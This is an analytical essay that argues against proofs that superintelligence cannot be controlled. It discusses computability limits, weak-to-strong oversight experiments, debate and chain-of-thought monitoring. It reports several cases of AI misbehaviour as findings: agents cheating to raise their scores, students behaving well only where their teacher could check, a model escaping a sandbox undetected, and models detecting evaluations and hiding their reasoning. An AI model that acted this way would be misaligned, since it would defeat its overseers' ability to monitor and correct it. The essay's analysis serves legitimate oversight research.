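| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

The gatekeeper can catch a program that opens the safe by running it until it does. No comparable method can confirm that a program will never open the safe. If one existed, people could use it to solve the halting problem. They would run any program T while using the method to check HaltHarm, which runs T and then opens the safe. Either T would stop, or the method would confirm that HaltHarm never opens the safe, which would show that T never stops.

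In the secret memo example, suppose a program publishes the number 0 when it receives memo A, but has so far published nothing when it receives memo B. It may be leaking which memo it received, or it may just be slower with memo B. In the customer example, a million answers do not show that the next customer will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

If a gatekeeper's rules never approve an unsafe program, they must reject some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle also shows how to write one of these. The program searches for evidence that would get it approved under the rules, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rules approved it, it would find the evidence and open the safe, so the rules would have approved an unsafe program. Since they never do that, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the rules cannot approve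 it. People could add it to the approved list by hand, but that would create a new set of rules, and someone could write a similar program against those.

A gatekeeper can live with such gaps. Let P be all the programs that are safe, O the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs that it does admit. It meets all its obligations and admits nothing unsafe if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A need not equal P. Suppose a company needs only bookkeeping programs, none of which needs an instruction that opens the safe. The gatekeeper can then read each program's code and admit exactly those without that instruction. It will reject some safe programs, such as those that contain the instruction but never execute it. Similarly, the Linux verifier for eBPF programs, which extend the core of the operating system, admits only those it can prove safe.

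Simple lists exclude a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a certain kind with three, four or five states. Admitting only models that contain no forbidden operation let in 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better list would admit more of the safe models, but somebody would have to work it out.

### Deadlines and random programs

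A time limit makes the question about the safe decidable. If a computer stops every program after T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this for every program. The proof again uses a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker approves the program well before the deadline, the program still has time to open the safe. If the checker refuses it, the program does nothing, so the checker has refused a safe program. To be right about such a program, the checker must take nearly as long as the program is allowed to run, up to a constant factor that depends on how efficiently the program can run the checker.

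Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right. Each of the other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit, was wrong at every limit about the program written against it.

The 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle generated caused far less trouble. There were 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and each ran for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe, leaving out the programs whose status nobody could settle. Short tests missed many of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but somewhat longer tests missed almost none:

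| Length of the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that it missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps or more | 0% |

Longer tests helped less with confidentiality. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. The wrongly rejected programs published the same endless report with either memo, but at different speeds, so one copy was always ahead of the other when the test ended.

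The random programs are a poor guide to a superintelligence, which could write a program that waits until any test is over. The harmless-looking Goldbach program, which opens the safe if it finds an exception, passed a test of a million steps, but no test of fixed length can show that it will never open the safe. If the makers do not trust a program's author, running the program for a while gives only weak evidence that it is safe, so they need a proof or a list of allowed operations.

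### Would a more intelligent checker do better?

A more intelligent checker would probably judge many more programs correctly, but it could not judge them all. If the checker is a program, however intelligent, someone can write another program that includes a copy of it and does the opposite of what the copy predicts. Pérez-Acle also considers a checker with a magical device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. For every ordinary program, this checker could decide whether the program will open the safe, but not whether it will keep the secret or answer every customer. The checker also could not solve the halting problem for machines that have the same device.

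This conflicts with Rudnick's view that a "super-superintelligence" could control an ordinary one. If the halting problem prevented control, a super-superintelligence would face it too, and so would a human trying to check the programs of a machine much less intelligent than themselves. The containment proof therefore doesn't support the capability premise. Someone who accepts both arguments has two unrelated reasons for pessimism, but has to drop Rudnick's exception for more intelligent controllers if control requires a perfect check.

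One of Pérez-Acle's results somewhat resembles the capability premise. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that must be right about every program using at most m bits of memory must itself use more than about m bits, since otherwise one of those programs could contain the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. But memory is not intelligence. A simple computer with a little over twice the program's memory could do the checking by running the program until it opens the safe or has had time to go through all its possible states. This method soon becomes useless in practice, because the number of possible states grows from 1,024 with 10 bits to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker that may refuse programs it cannot judge does not need to be larger than the programs.

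Gumbau Mezquita comes closer to Rudnick, because he argues that overseers fail whether they are weaker than the machine or equal to it. He defines a weaker overseer as one that sees the machine's behavior on only a fixed part of all possible inputs. If it tests the machine on questions 1 to 1,000, for example, the machine could change only its answer to question 1,001 without the overseer detecting it. An overseer able to represent everything the machine might do would have to be just as expressive, meaning able to carry out any computation. In his view, such an overseer is itself a general AI and needs its own overseer.

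The argument about weaker overseers is a good objection to relying on tests, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it too far by applying it to every check that finishes in finite time. A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. If a program doubles any whole number it receives, one line of algebra proves that the result is always even, and a proof checker can verify that proof without running the program.

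Gumbau Mezquita's argument about equal overseers depends on treating expressive machines as general AIs. A laptop with enough memory can carry out any computation, but it is not intelligent. His theorem also assumes that every overseer keeps rewriting itself. People could build one that does not, and the theorem would not apply to it. They could also make the machine wait after each change until the overseer has finished checking. He accepts that this would prevent the machine from acting on unchecked changes. He also notes that his theorems do not show that any particular system will ever become unsafe.

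### Machines built to be checkable

The opposing proposal is to build only machines that are certain to stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard, but argue that builders do not have to start with an arbitrary program. Builders can start with a few components proved to meet the standard and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

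Suppose the standard is that a program must output an even number. One approved component outputs 2 and another outputs 10. One approved operation runs two programs and adds their results, and another multiplies the results instead. Any program built from these parts outputs an even number, because sums and products of even numbers are even. There are infinitely many such programs, and nobody has to test any of them. Proving that an AI is harmless would be far harder, because people would need a definition of harmlessness, and components and operations that preserve it.

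Many neural networks are certain to stop, because they carry out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input. People could in principle check such a network by trying every input, but even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the output. A separate judge program approves or rejects each answer, and the system replaces every rejected answer with a standard one that the judge accepts. In their simplest example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and the filter forces its answer to lie between 0 and 1. This works however intelligent the network is, and the filter only has to compare two numbers. Filtering out harmful answers would require a judge that recognizes them, which Melo and colleagues identify as the main difficulty.

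The halting problem applies again to agents, because a language model may stop after each answer, but an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps. They recommend a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, small enough for people to have some hope of analyzing the machine. At a trillion steps a second, they would take about 38,000 years, so the limit would hardly restrict the machine. But by Pérez-Acle's theorem, a perfect check of every program with that limit could take nearly as long. Melo and colleagues accept that a guarantee of stopping makes a machine's alignment decidable, but doesn't make it quick to check or ensure that the machine is aligned. A machine that is certain to stop can also do terrible harm before it stops.

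Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss such restrictions in advance, arguing that a superintelligence useful against epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a language that can express any computation, and the state of the world as its input. They wrote this before AI models began proving properties of ordinary software on a large scale, so people can now verify more than Alfonseca and colleagues expected. Their objection concerns usefulness, and it may still be right about what people would want from a superintelligence. But Rudnick's conclusion would be false if humans could control even a less useful one.

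A machine that rewrites itself could also become a program that its makers cannot check. They could prevent this by allowing only changes from a short approved list, each of which keeps the program checkable. Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may then no longer apply. The halting problem rules out a single perfect test for all programs, but it does not prevent people from controlling a program they built to be easy to check.

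### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy has a much shorter argument against complete control, which resembles Turing's program C. He imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to a machine under explicit control, which follows orders literally. If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so he concludes that it is uncontrolled in both cases. He compares the order to the sentence "This sentence is false," which can be neither true nor false. Haider repeats the paradox in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* with the order "Disobey this order" and infers that explicit control is structurally flawed.

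The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order that can be put into words. But controlling a machine does not require it to carry out contradictory orders. A calculator cannot divide 5 by 0, and it displays an error message when told to, but it is still under its user's control. A machine could respond to "Disobey!" in the same way, by reporting that it cannot carry out the order and waiting for another one. If it carries out every order that can be carried out, its owner has as much control as anyone could have.

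Yampolskiy distinguishes his paradox from an order that nobody can fulfill, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because a machine that obeys an order to disobey also disobeys it. The distinction is real, but it does not help his argument. If control required a machine to carry out every order, the triangle order alone would prove control impossible. If control requires only that the machine carry out the orders it can, neither order proves that.

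The order is also paradoxical only if it applies to itself. Suppose a woman tells a robot to disobey her next order, and then tells it to sit down. The robot stays standing, which obeys her first order. Her instructions may be foolish, but they limit what the robot does.

In a comment on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of Yampolskiy's argument, a reader objects that the argument relies on "grossly non-central semantics" instead of what people normally mean by control. The reader also complains that Yampolskiy discusses two extremes, explicit and delegated control, and dismisses everything between them as a trade-off without showing that none of it could work. Both complaints seem fair. The "Disobey!" paradox refutes only explicit control, which Yampolskiy himself thinks nobody should want. Implicit and aligned control could still work, though without a guarantee.

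Haider sets the standard that high, defining complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this is impossible, then recommends monitoring AI systems, detecting harmful behavior early and letting people intervene. These recommendations make sense only if people can sometimes limit what an AI does, which is the kind of control that Rudnick claims is impossible with a superintelligence.

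The order "Disobey!" also has nothing to do with superintelligence. No robot can carry it out, no matter how intelligent the robot or the one giving the order is.

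## Experiments in which weaker AI models oversee stronger ones

Nobody can test the capability premise directly until a superintelligence exists. But researchers can put a weaker AI model in charge of a stronger one, repeat this with pairs further apart in ability, and measure how often the weaker model keeps control. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this with four games.

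### Rating an overseer

In each game, an overseer tries to enforce a limit and an opponent tries to get past it. Engels and colleagues had language models play both roles against one another, then converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has a rating of G and the opponent a rating of H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

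p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model may be better at catching tricks than at playing them. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The main question is how far general ability translates into skill at a particular game. They propose that it does so only between two levels, g₁ and g₂:

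- Below g₁, skill stays at a low plateau. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly brighter toddler does too.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises by α points for each extra point of general ability.
- Above g₂, skill stays at a high plateau, because the player already plays as well as the game allows.

The researchers tested this on Counting-to-21, a simple version of the game Nim. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then counting 5 − k numbers whenever the opponent counts k, which takes her to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers explained the rules to various models, had each write a program to play the game, and let the programs compete. The results roughly followed the three stages, and the ratings stopped rising once the models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models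 did not fit the pattern well, perhaps because Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like.

The high plateau matters for the capability premise because an overseer that has reached it does as well against a superintelligence as against an equal, like the child who has learned noughts and crosses. It is unclear how many real oversight tasks have such a plateau within human reach. Engels and colleagues assumed there was none when they estimated success rates for their four main games.

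### Four oversight games

In Mafia, five villagers are the overseers, and a sixth player is secretly the opponent. Each night the opponent eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors argue and vote someone out. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer, as judge, reads the transcript and picks a winner. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program and the overseer reviews the code. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

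The last column of the table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when it is 400 points behind in general ability:

| Game | Were stronger overseers better? | Were stronger opponents better? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes | No | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Yes | Yes, but the gain was smaller | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slightly | Yes, much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Yes | Hardly | 9.4% |

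In Debate, the judge's estimated success is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. This difference helps make Debate look far safer than the others.

Engels and colleagues calculated the four percentages from straight lines drawn through the models' ratings, so none is an observed win rate. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers in the games actually played. The estimate of 10.0% therefore seems to depend on extending the lines well beyond the results. The stronger opponents won more often because more of their programs worked. They were no better at hiding a fault in a working program.

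The results for Wargames and Debate fit poorly with Rudnick's view that only relative intelligence counts. In both games, greater capability helped the overseer but hardly helped its opponent. Engels and colleagues suggest that the Wargames result may have arisen because the models all used similar strategies. The narrator may also have affected it, since persuading the narrator that an AI has escaped is much easier than escaping.

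### Overseeing in several steps

The percentages also assume that the overseer can use intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The steps are smaller, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success are multiplied together. If two steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 36%.

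Whether extra steps help depends on how much the game favors the overseer. The next table applies the study's formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role:

| Overseer's chance against an equal | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 91% | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 99% | 91% | 94% | 94% |

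Changing the task makes much more difference here than adding steps. Intermediate models only add more chances to fail in a fair game, while even one step usually succeeds across the same gap in ability if the game strongly favors the overseer. Engels and colleagues similarly recommend choosing forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

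### A gradient, with some caution

The study is evidence that, for current models, oversight generally gets harder as the gap in ability grows, and that the difficulty depends heavily on the task. The first finding gives some support to Rudnick's intuition. But the capability premise is true only if every overseer less intelligent than a superintelligence must fail, however small the gap and whatever the task, and nothing in these results suggests such a cutoff.

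The study is weaker evidence against a cutoff than it may seem, because the Elo formula never gives a probability of zero. An overseer 4,000 points behind would still have about one chance in ten billion of winning, so the smooth decline is partly built into the method. A poor fit between the win rates and the formula would have been a warning, but all the models were far below superintelligence. If Rudnick's threshold lies above every existing model, the experiments could not have found it.

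The games are also simple. The faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, and the researchers tried only one arrangement of players in Mafia. They prompted models to act as opponents but did not train any to evade oversight. A trained opponent might do considerably better, and so might a trained overseer. In Debate, the two models argued against each other as instructed, but more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

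Even so, the estimated failure rates, from 48% to 91%, are far higher than would be accepted for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention that US regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. The risk also grows with repeated tests. If each test has a 10% chance of permanently ending an overseer's control, the overseer is more likely than not to have lost control after seven tests. If the chance is 1%, this takes 69 tests.

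### Weak teachers and strong students

An overseer can also train a stronger model instead of watching it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a weak model could teach a much stronger one without dragging it down to its own level. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to answer questions, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained GPT-4 on these faulty labels and compared it with a copy of GPT-4 trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

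(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 90% with correct labels. If the student scores 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4, as the student, typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for staying confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the teacher. But it usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies train models to behave well.

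The student did better than its teacher because it already had a lot of knowledge about the tasks, and the labels only had to indicate which of its abilities to use. This is encouraging for motivation selection, since a teacher may be able to direct a stronger mind toward a goal that the teacher could not pursue as well itself. But GPT-4 was not trying to mislead its teacher, so the experiment provides little evidence about a student with a different goal.

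Wenkai Yang and colleagues examined that danger in a 2025 conference paper, *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They gave students a second goal that conflicted with the one their teachers taught. The students tended to behave well on questions the teacher could answer and worse on those it couldn't. The problem grew with the gap between teacher and student, and using an intermediate model reduced it somewhat. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found another problem the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Students gain more from teachers whose knowledge differs from their own, but models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes an overseer more likely to miss errors.

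In 2026 Anthropic reported using AI agents to look for better ways to train a larger student model with a small teacher model. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models. Nine copies of Claude then raised this to 97% in five days. This shows how much room for improvement there was on one small problem, but the best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its full-sized models. People would still have to check the agents' work, because some agents tried to raise their scores by cheating.

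### New results on debate

Debate relies on the idea that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may still recognize it when an equally capable opponent points it out. The theory comes from interactive proofs. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. However, these judges lacked information more than intelligence, so the experiment only partly tested oversight across a gap in capability.

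Engels and colleagues varied the models' ability more widely. On three of their four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. This is roughly what supporters of debate hope for, because one side's extra ability cancels out the other's. On the fourth set, the judge's ability made little difference either.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2025) combined debate with weak-to-strong training. A weak teacher model read debates between copies of a stronger model before labeling examples, which made its labels better for training. The debates gave the teacher useful information even though they came from an untrusted model.

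A harder problem is that a dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in which one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each of them is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those estimates would not change the conclusion, which may not be true of many real arguments. Still, the result is an example of how changing the rules of a debate can solve a problem that would otherwise require a more intelligent judge.

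### Monitoring at the end of 2026

Companies that run AI agents now often have one model monitor another. The monitor reads what the agent does and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes down while working. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that monitors catch more misbehavior when they can read this reasoning, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It also finds that a weak monitor gets better at overseeing a stronger agent when it has more time to think, so extra time can make up for some lack of ability.

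That advantage may not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that much of today's oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. In December the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published test results in which these conditions had begun to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

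One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning on hard problems. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

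In another test, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded undetected in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model's refusals therefore prevented more escapes than the sandbox and the monitor together. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

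The refusals may be less reassuring than they look, because the model may have detected that it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If models behave better when they suspect a test, researchers will overestimate how well those models behave outside tests.

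METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a related concern about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims nobody intended) as low, arguing first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their fairly light review relied on Anthropic's report alone, so it is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

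If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as models improve, unless oversight improves too. This serious practical worry is close to what Rudnick fears, but it is a prediction about particular models and current oversight methods, both of which can change. For example, developers could avoid training methods that make a model's written reasoning harder to read. The capability premise would require every possible oversight method to fail, including methods nobody has tried. Neither a falling nor a rising success rate could settle whether that is true.

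Researchers may not have much time to improve the methods. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

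## Whether control is impossible in every possible world

No experiment can show that something fails in every possible world, so Rudnick's conclusion has to come from logic and definitions. The ten-step argument is valid, but it shows that control is impossible in every possible world only if steps 1 and 5 hold in every possible world. Step 1 has two readings. Either one, if true, is true in every possible world, and the more modest one is true by definition. Step 5 does not hold in every possible world, and a short story about a world where it fails is enough to show this.

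### Two readings of step 1

On the modest reading, which is all the proof needs, step 1 means that whatever counts as a superintelligence in a given world is more intelligent than every human there. But the word "essentially" and the comparison with Socrates, who could not have failed to be human, suggest that Rudnick also has particular machines in mind:

□ ∀x (S(x) → □ ∀y (H(y) → x > y))

The extra box makes the claim much stronger. It requires a machine that is a superintelligence in one world to be more intelligent than every human in every other world where it exists. That is doubtful, because the same machine could have had less memory.

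On the modest reading, the conclusion covers only machines that fit the definition, so it may allow more than Rudnick intended. Suppose a laboratory permanently caps the memory of a machine that would otherwise have become superintelligent. Rudnick's conclusion permits this, because the machine never fits the definition. Even a successful proof would not identify any particular machine that people could not have controlled.

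### From true to necessary

In every possible world, if every coin in a purse is a penny, there is no euro in it. Suppose every coin in Anna's purse is in fact a penny. Then she has no euro in it, but she could have had one if a shopkeeper had given her different change. In symbols, □(A → B) and A together imply B, but deriving □B requires □A.

Step 5, the capability premise, is part of A in Rudnick's proof, but he supports it with the AI-box experiments, the comparison with chess and the laws of physics. The gatekeepers in the experiments could have refused to release the AI, and the comparison with chess supports at most the claim that control is physically impossible. In a world whose laws let nothing pass through glass, a superintelligence in a sealed glass jar could not get out.

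A defender could reply that experience sometimes reveals necessary truths. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that chemists discovered one when they found that water is H₂O, because anything without hydrogen would not be water, whatever it looked like. His example works because chemical composition is part of what water is. Intelligence does not seem to be part of what limiting is, since locks and rivers also limit people.

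The premise is easier to defend as a hypothesis about our world. In his essay *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar claim, that only a superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent. He finds it "worryingly plausible" but not "fully obvious". That plausibility is a good reason for caution, but it can't support a claim about all possible worlds.

### A superintelligence with one lamp

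In one possible world, there are only forty people. One of them, Nora, has built a machine that is better than all forty at every intellectual task, including strategy and predicting what people will do. Its only output is a lamp, which it can light or leave dark at noon each day. It runs on a sealed thirty-day battery that nobody can recharge or replace, and Nora holds the only switch. The laws of nature in this world prevent the machine from affecting anything outside itself except through the lamp.

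The machine is a superintelligence, so step 1 holds. Steps 3 and 4 require only that someone limits the machine if humans have solved the control problem. Nora limits it, so both steps hold. Step 5 is false because Nora is less intelligent than the machine. Her limit is also significant control in Rudnick's sense. She could have given the machine arms and a radio, so the limit exists only because she imposed it, and it lasts until the machine stops for good.

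Something this helpless can still be a superintelligence. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, almost completely paralyzed by a stroke, dictated a book by blinking his left eyelid. He would have been no less intelligent if he had lost the use of that eyelid too.

Stories can hide contradictions. Someone could write a story about a mathematician who finds the largest whole number, and it would still be impossible. One way to check the argument's form is to strip the story down to a world with two things in it:

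- m is a superintelligence with an intelligence of 10.
- n is a human with an intelligence of 3.
- n limits m, and humans have solved the control problem for m.

Every premise except step 5 is true here and the conclusion is false, so the other premises don't imply step 5 or the conclusion by logic alone. The case could still be impossible if the ordinary meanings of "more intelligent" and "limit" contradict each other in a way the symbols don't capture. The idea of a largest whole number contains a contradiction that anyone can show by adding 1. Rudnick's argument requires a contradiction in the case of Nora and her machine, but nobody has shown one.

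The lamp example refutes Rudnick's closing statement that humans cannot possibly have significant control over a superintelligence. It does not show that humans could solve the control problem as he defines it, since Nora can prevent the machine from doing most things but can't make it do whatever she wants. Showing that would require imagining a different world, in which people have a training method that permanently gives a machine any goal they choose. That world is harder to picture in detail, so it is easier to suspect that it hides a contradiction. But without step 5, Rudnick's proof does not show a contradiction there either.

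A similar point about our own world appears in Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, scores intelligence (I), usable knowledge (K) and control (C, the actions open to an agent) from 0 to 1, and represents the agent's power to affect the world as

IKC + KC + C

An agent with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. Halving its intelligence lowers the score to 0.175, while halving its control lowers it to 0.1. If C is 0, the score is 0 however intelligent the agent is. The formula is Luuk's hypothesis, not a finding, and it does little to address the main worry, which is that a superintelligence would use its intelligence to increase C. But it does separate intelligence from control, which Rudnick treats as the same thing.

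### Persuading the person with the switch

Rudnick would probably reply that the machine would persuade Nora to help it. A lamp that could blink freely could spell out any message in Morse code, but Nora's lamp is either on or off at noon each day for thirty days. That allows 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, which is enough to encode any six-letter message, such as HELP ME.

Six letters might be enough for a superintelligence that understood Nora perfectly to persuade her. But to show that control is impossible, the argument has to establish that she gives in to such a machine in every possible world that contains one. In some of those worlds she never looks at the lamp. In others she looks and feels sorry for the machine, but doesn't know how to connect it to anything else. The claim that she would probably give in is only a prediction about people like us.

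A commenter in the forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* worries that control loses its meaning if the machine can shape what its controllers decide. To prevent this, the commenter writes, people would have to make the machine treat the human skull as a boundary its influence may not cross. Another participant answers that the idea of control isn't incoherent just because people don't know how to specify what they want. This seems right. A voter misled by a newspaper has less control over the government than she thinks, but "democratic control" still means something, and newspapers differ in how much they mislead.

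Luuk proposes dividing authority in real-world systems so that no single conversation can authorize anything important. A dangerous action might need approval from several people, who confirm it through separate channels or with physical keys. Luuk accepts that restricting what machines can do would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a fatal flaw that a superintelligence would find, but that premise does not follow from superintelligence. The machine would have to locate the flaw, have enough access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and each of these depends on how people built the particular system. Luuk admits that the defense is weakest where everything is digital and no physical step slows the machine.

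### A machine that could escape anything

Another possible reply is that a machine stuck in Nora's hut is not *truly* superintelligent. Rudnick comes close to this when he writes that a truly superintelligent machine "will be able to shrug off those moves", meaning people's best attempts at control. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, suggests that "a true superintelligence might simply elude constraint". The word "might" keeps this a prediction. Without it, the claim would make eluding constraint part of the definition of a "true" superintelligence.

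If a superintelligence is defined as something that can escape any limit, then nobody can limit one, and steps 3 to 9 are unnecessary. Rudnick would also have to give up his view that an even more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, because that control would be a limit.

The definition may not apply to anything. If people encrypt a message with a one-time pad and destroy the key, no machine can recover the message except by luck. A machine that could escape every limit people might impose would have to be able to recover it, so no such machine could exist. The claim that such a machine is uncontrollable would then be true only because there are no such machines.

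Rudnick could narrow the definition to limits that matter, such as confinement. But a laboratory building a machine that thinks better than people do couldn't tell from the definition whether that machine could also escape confinement. Someone would have to show that thinking well enough always brings the power to escape, which is close to what the capability premise was supposed to establish.

### More intelligent than which humans?

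Step 1 does not specify whether humans are considered individually or together, or whether they may use tools. Good's definition, for example, does not specify whether the clever man has a computer.

The choice affects whom the proof would cover, even if the capability premise were true:

| The machine is more intelligent than | Humans whom the proof would rule out as controllers | Humans it would leave out |
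|---|---|---|
| each person without tools | one person working alone with bare hands | groups, and anyone with tools |
| everyone together without tools | any group without tools | anyone with tools |
| each person with the best available tools | any one person | groups |
| everyone together with all their tools | everyone | nobody |

Suppose a machine is more intelligent than any unaided person, and an engineer limits it with the help of a computer. The capability premise then implies that the engineer and the computer together are at least as intelligent as the machine. This does not contradict step 1, in which the machine is compared with the engineer alone.

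People would probably use such help. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects that an AI trying to persuade someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) takes this forecast from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. Using an assistant partly shifts the problem to controlling the assistant, and if the assistant is a superintelligence, Rudnick's argument applies to it too. But many useful tools, such as switches and proof checkers, have no goals or intelligence.

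Rudnick could avoid the ambiguity by choosing the last row of the table, but whether a given machine qualified might then change whenever somebody invented a better tool.

Even then, the capability premise would fail, because Nora could still switch off her machine even if it could out-think all forty people and every tool they own.

### Weaker claims of impossibility

Other writers who call control impossible usually mean something weaker than Rudnick does. Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *On Doing the Impossible* that people use the word so readily because, when they don't understand a subject, they look for a solution, find none, and conclude that none exists. He once ignored the problem of making AI friendly because he thought it obviously impossible to deceive a superintelligence about the right thing to do. The problem later seemed to him extremely difficult but not impossible.

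Yudkowsky thinks that proving something impossible requires understanding it. People can prove that no arrangement of gears will run forever without power because they know how gears and energy work, but nobody understands minds that well. He thought there might be reasons why friendly AI was *humanly* impossible, but he considered it more likely that the problem was solvable and that nobody would solve it in time. By 2022 he was much gloomier and listed reasons to expect disaster, but he added that he was not claiming success was impossible in principle. Remmelt Ellen, who is trying to have the problem proved unsolvable, quotes this remark in the essay *The Control Problem*.

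Yampolskiy denies only that complete and guaranteed control is possible. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Nora hardly benefits from her machine, so it is not a counterexample to his view.

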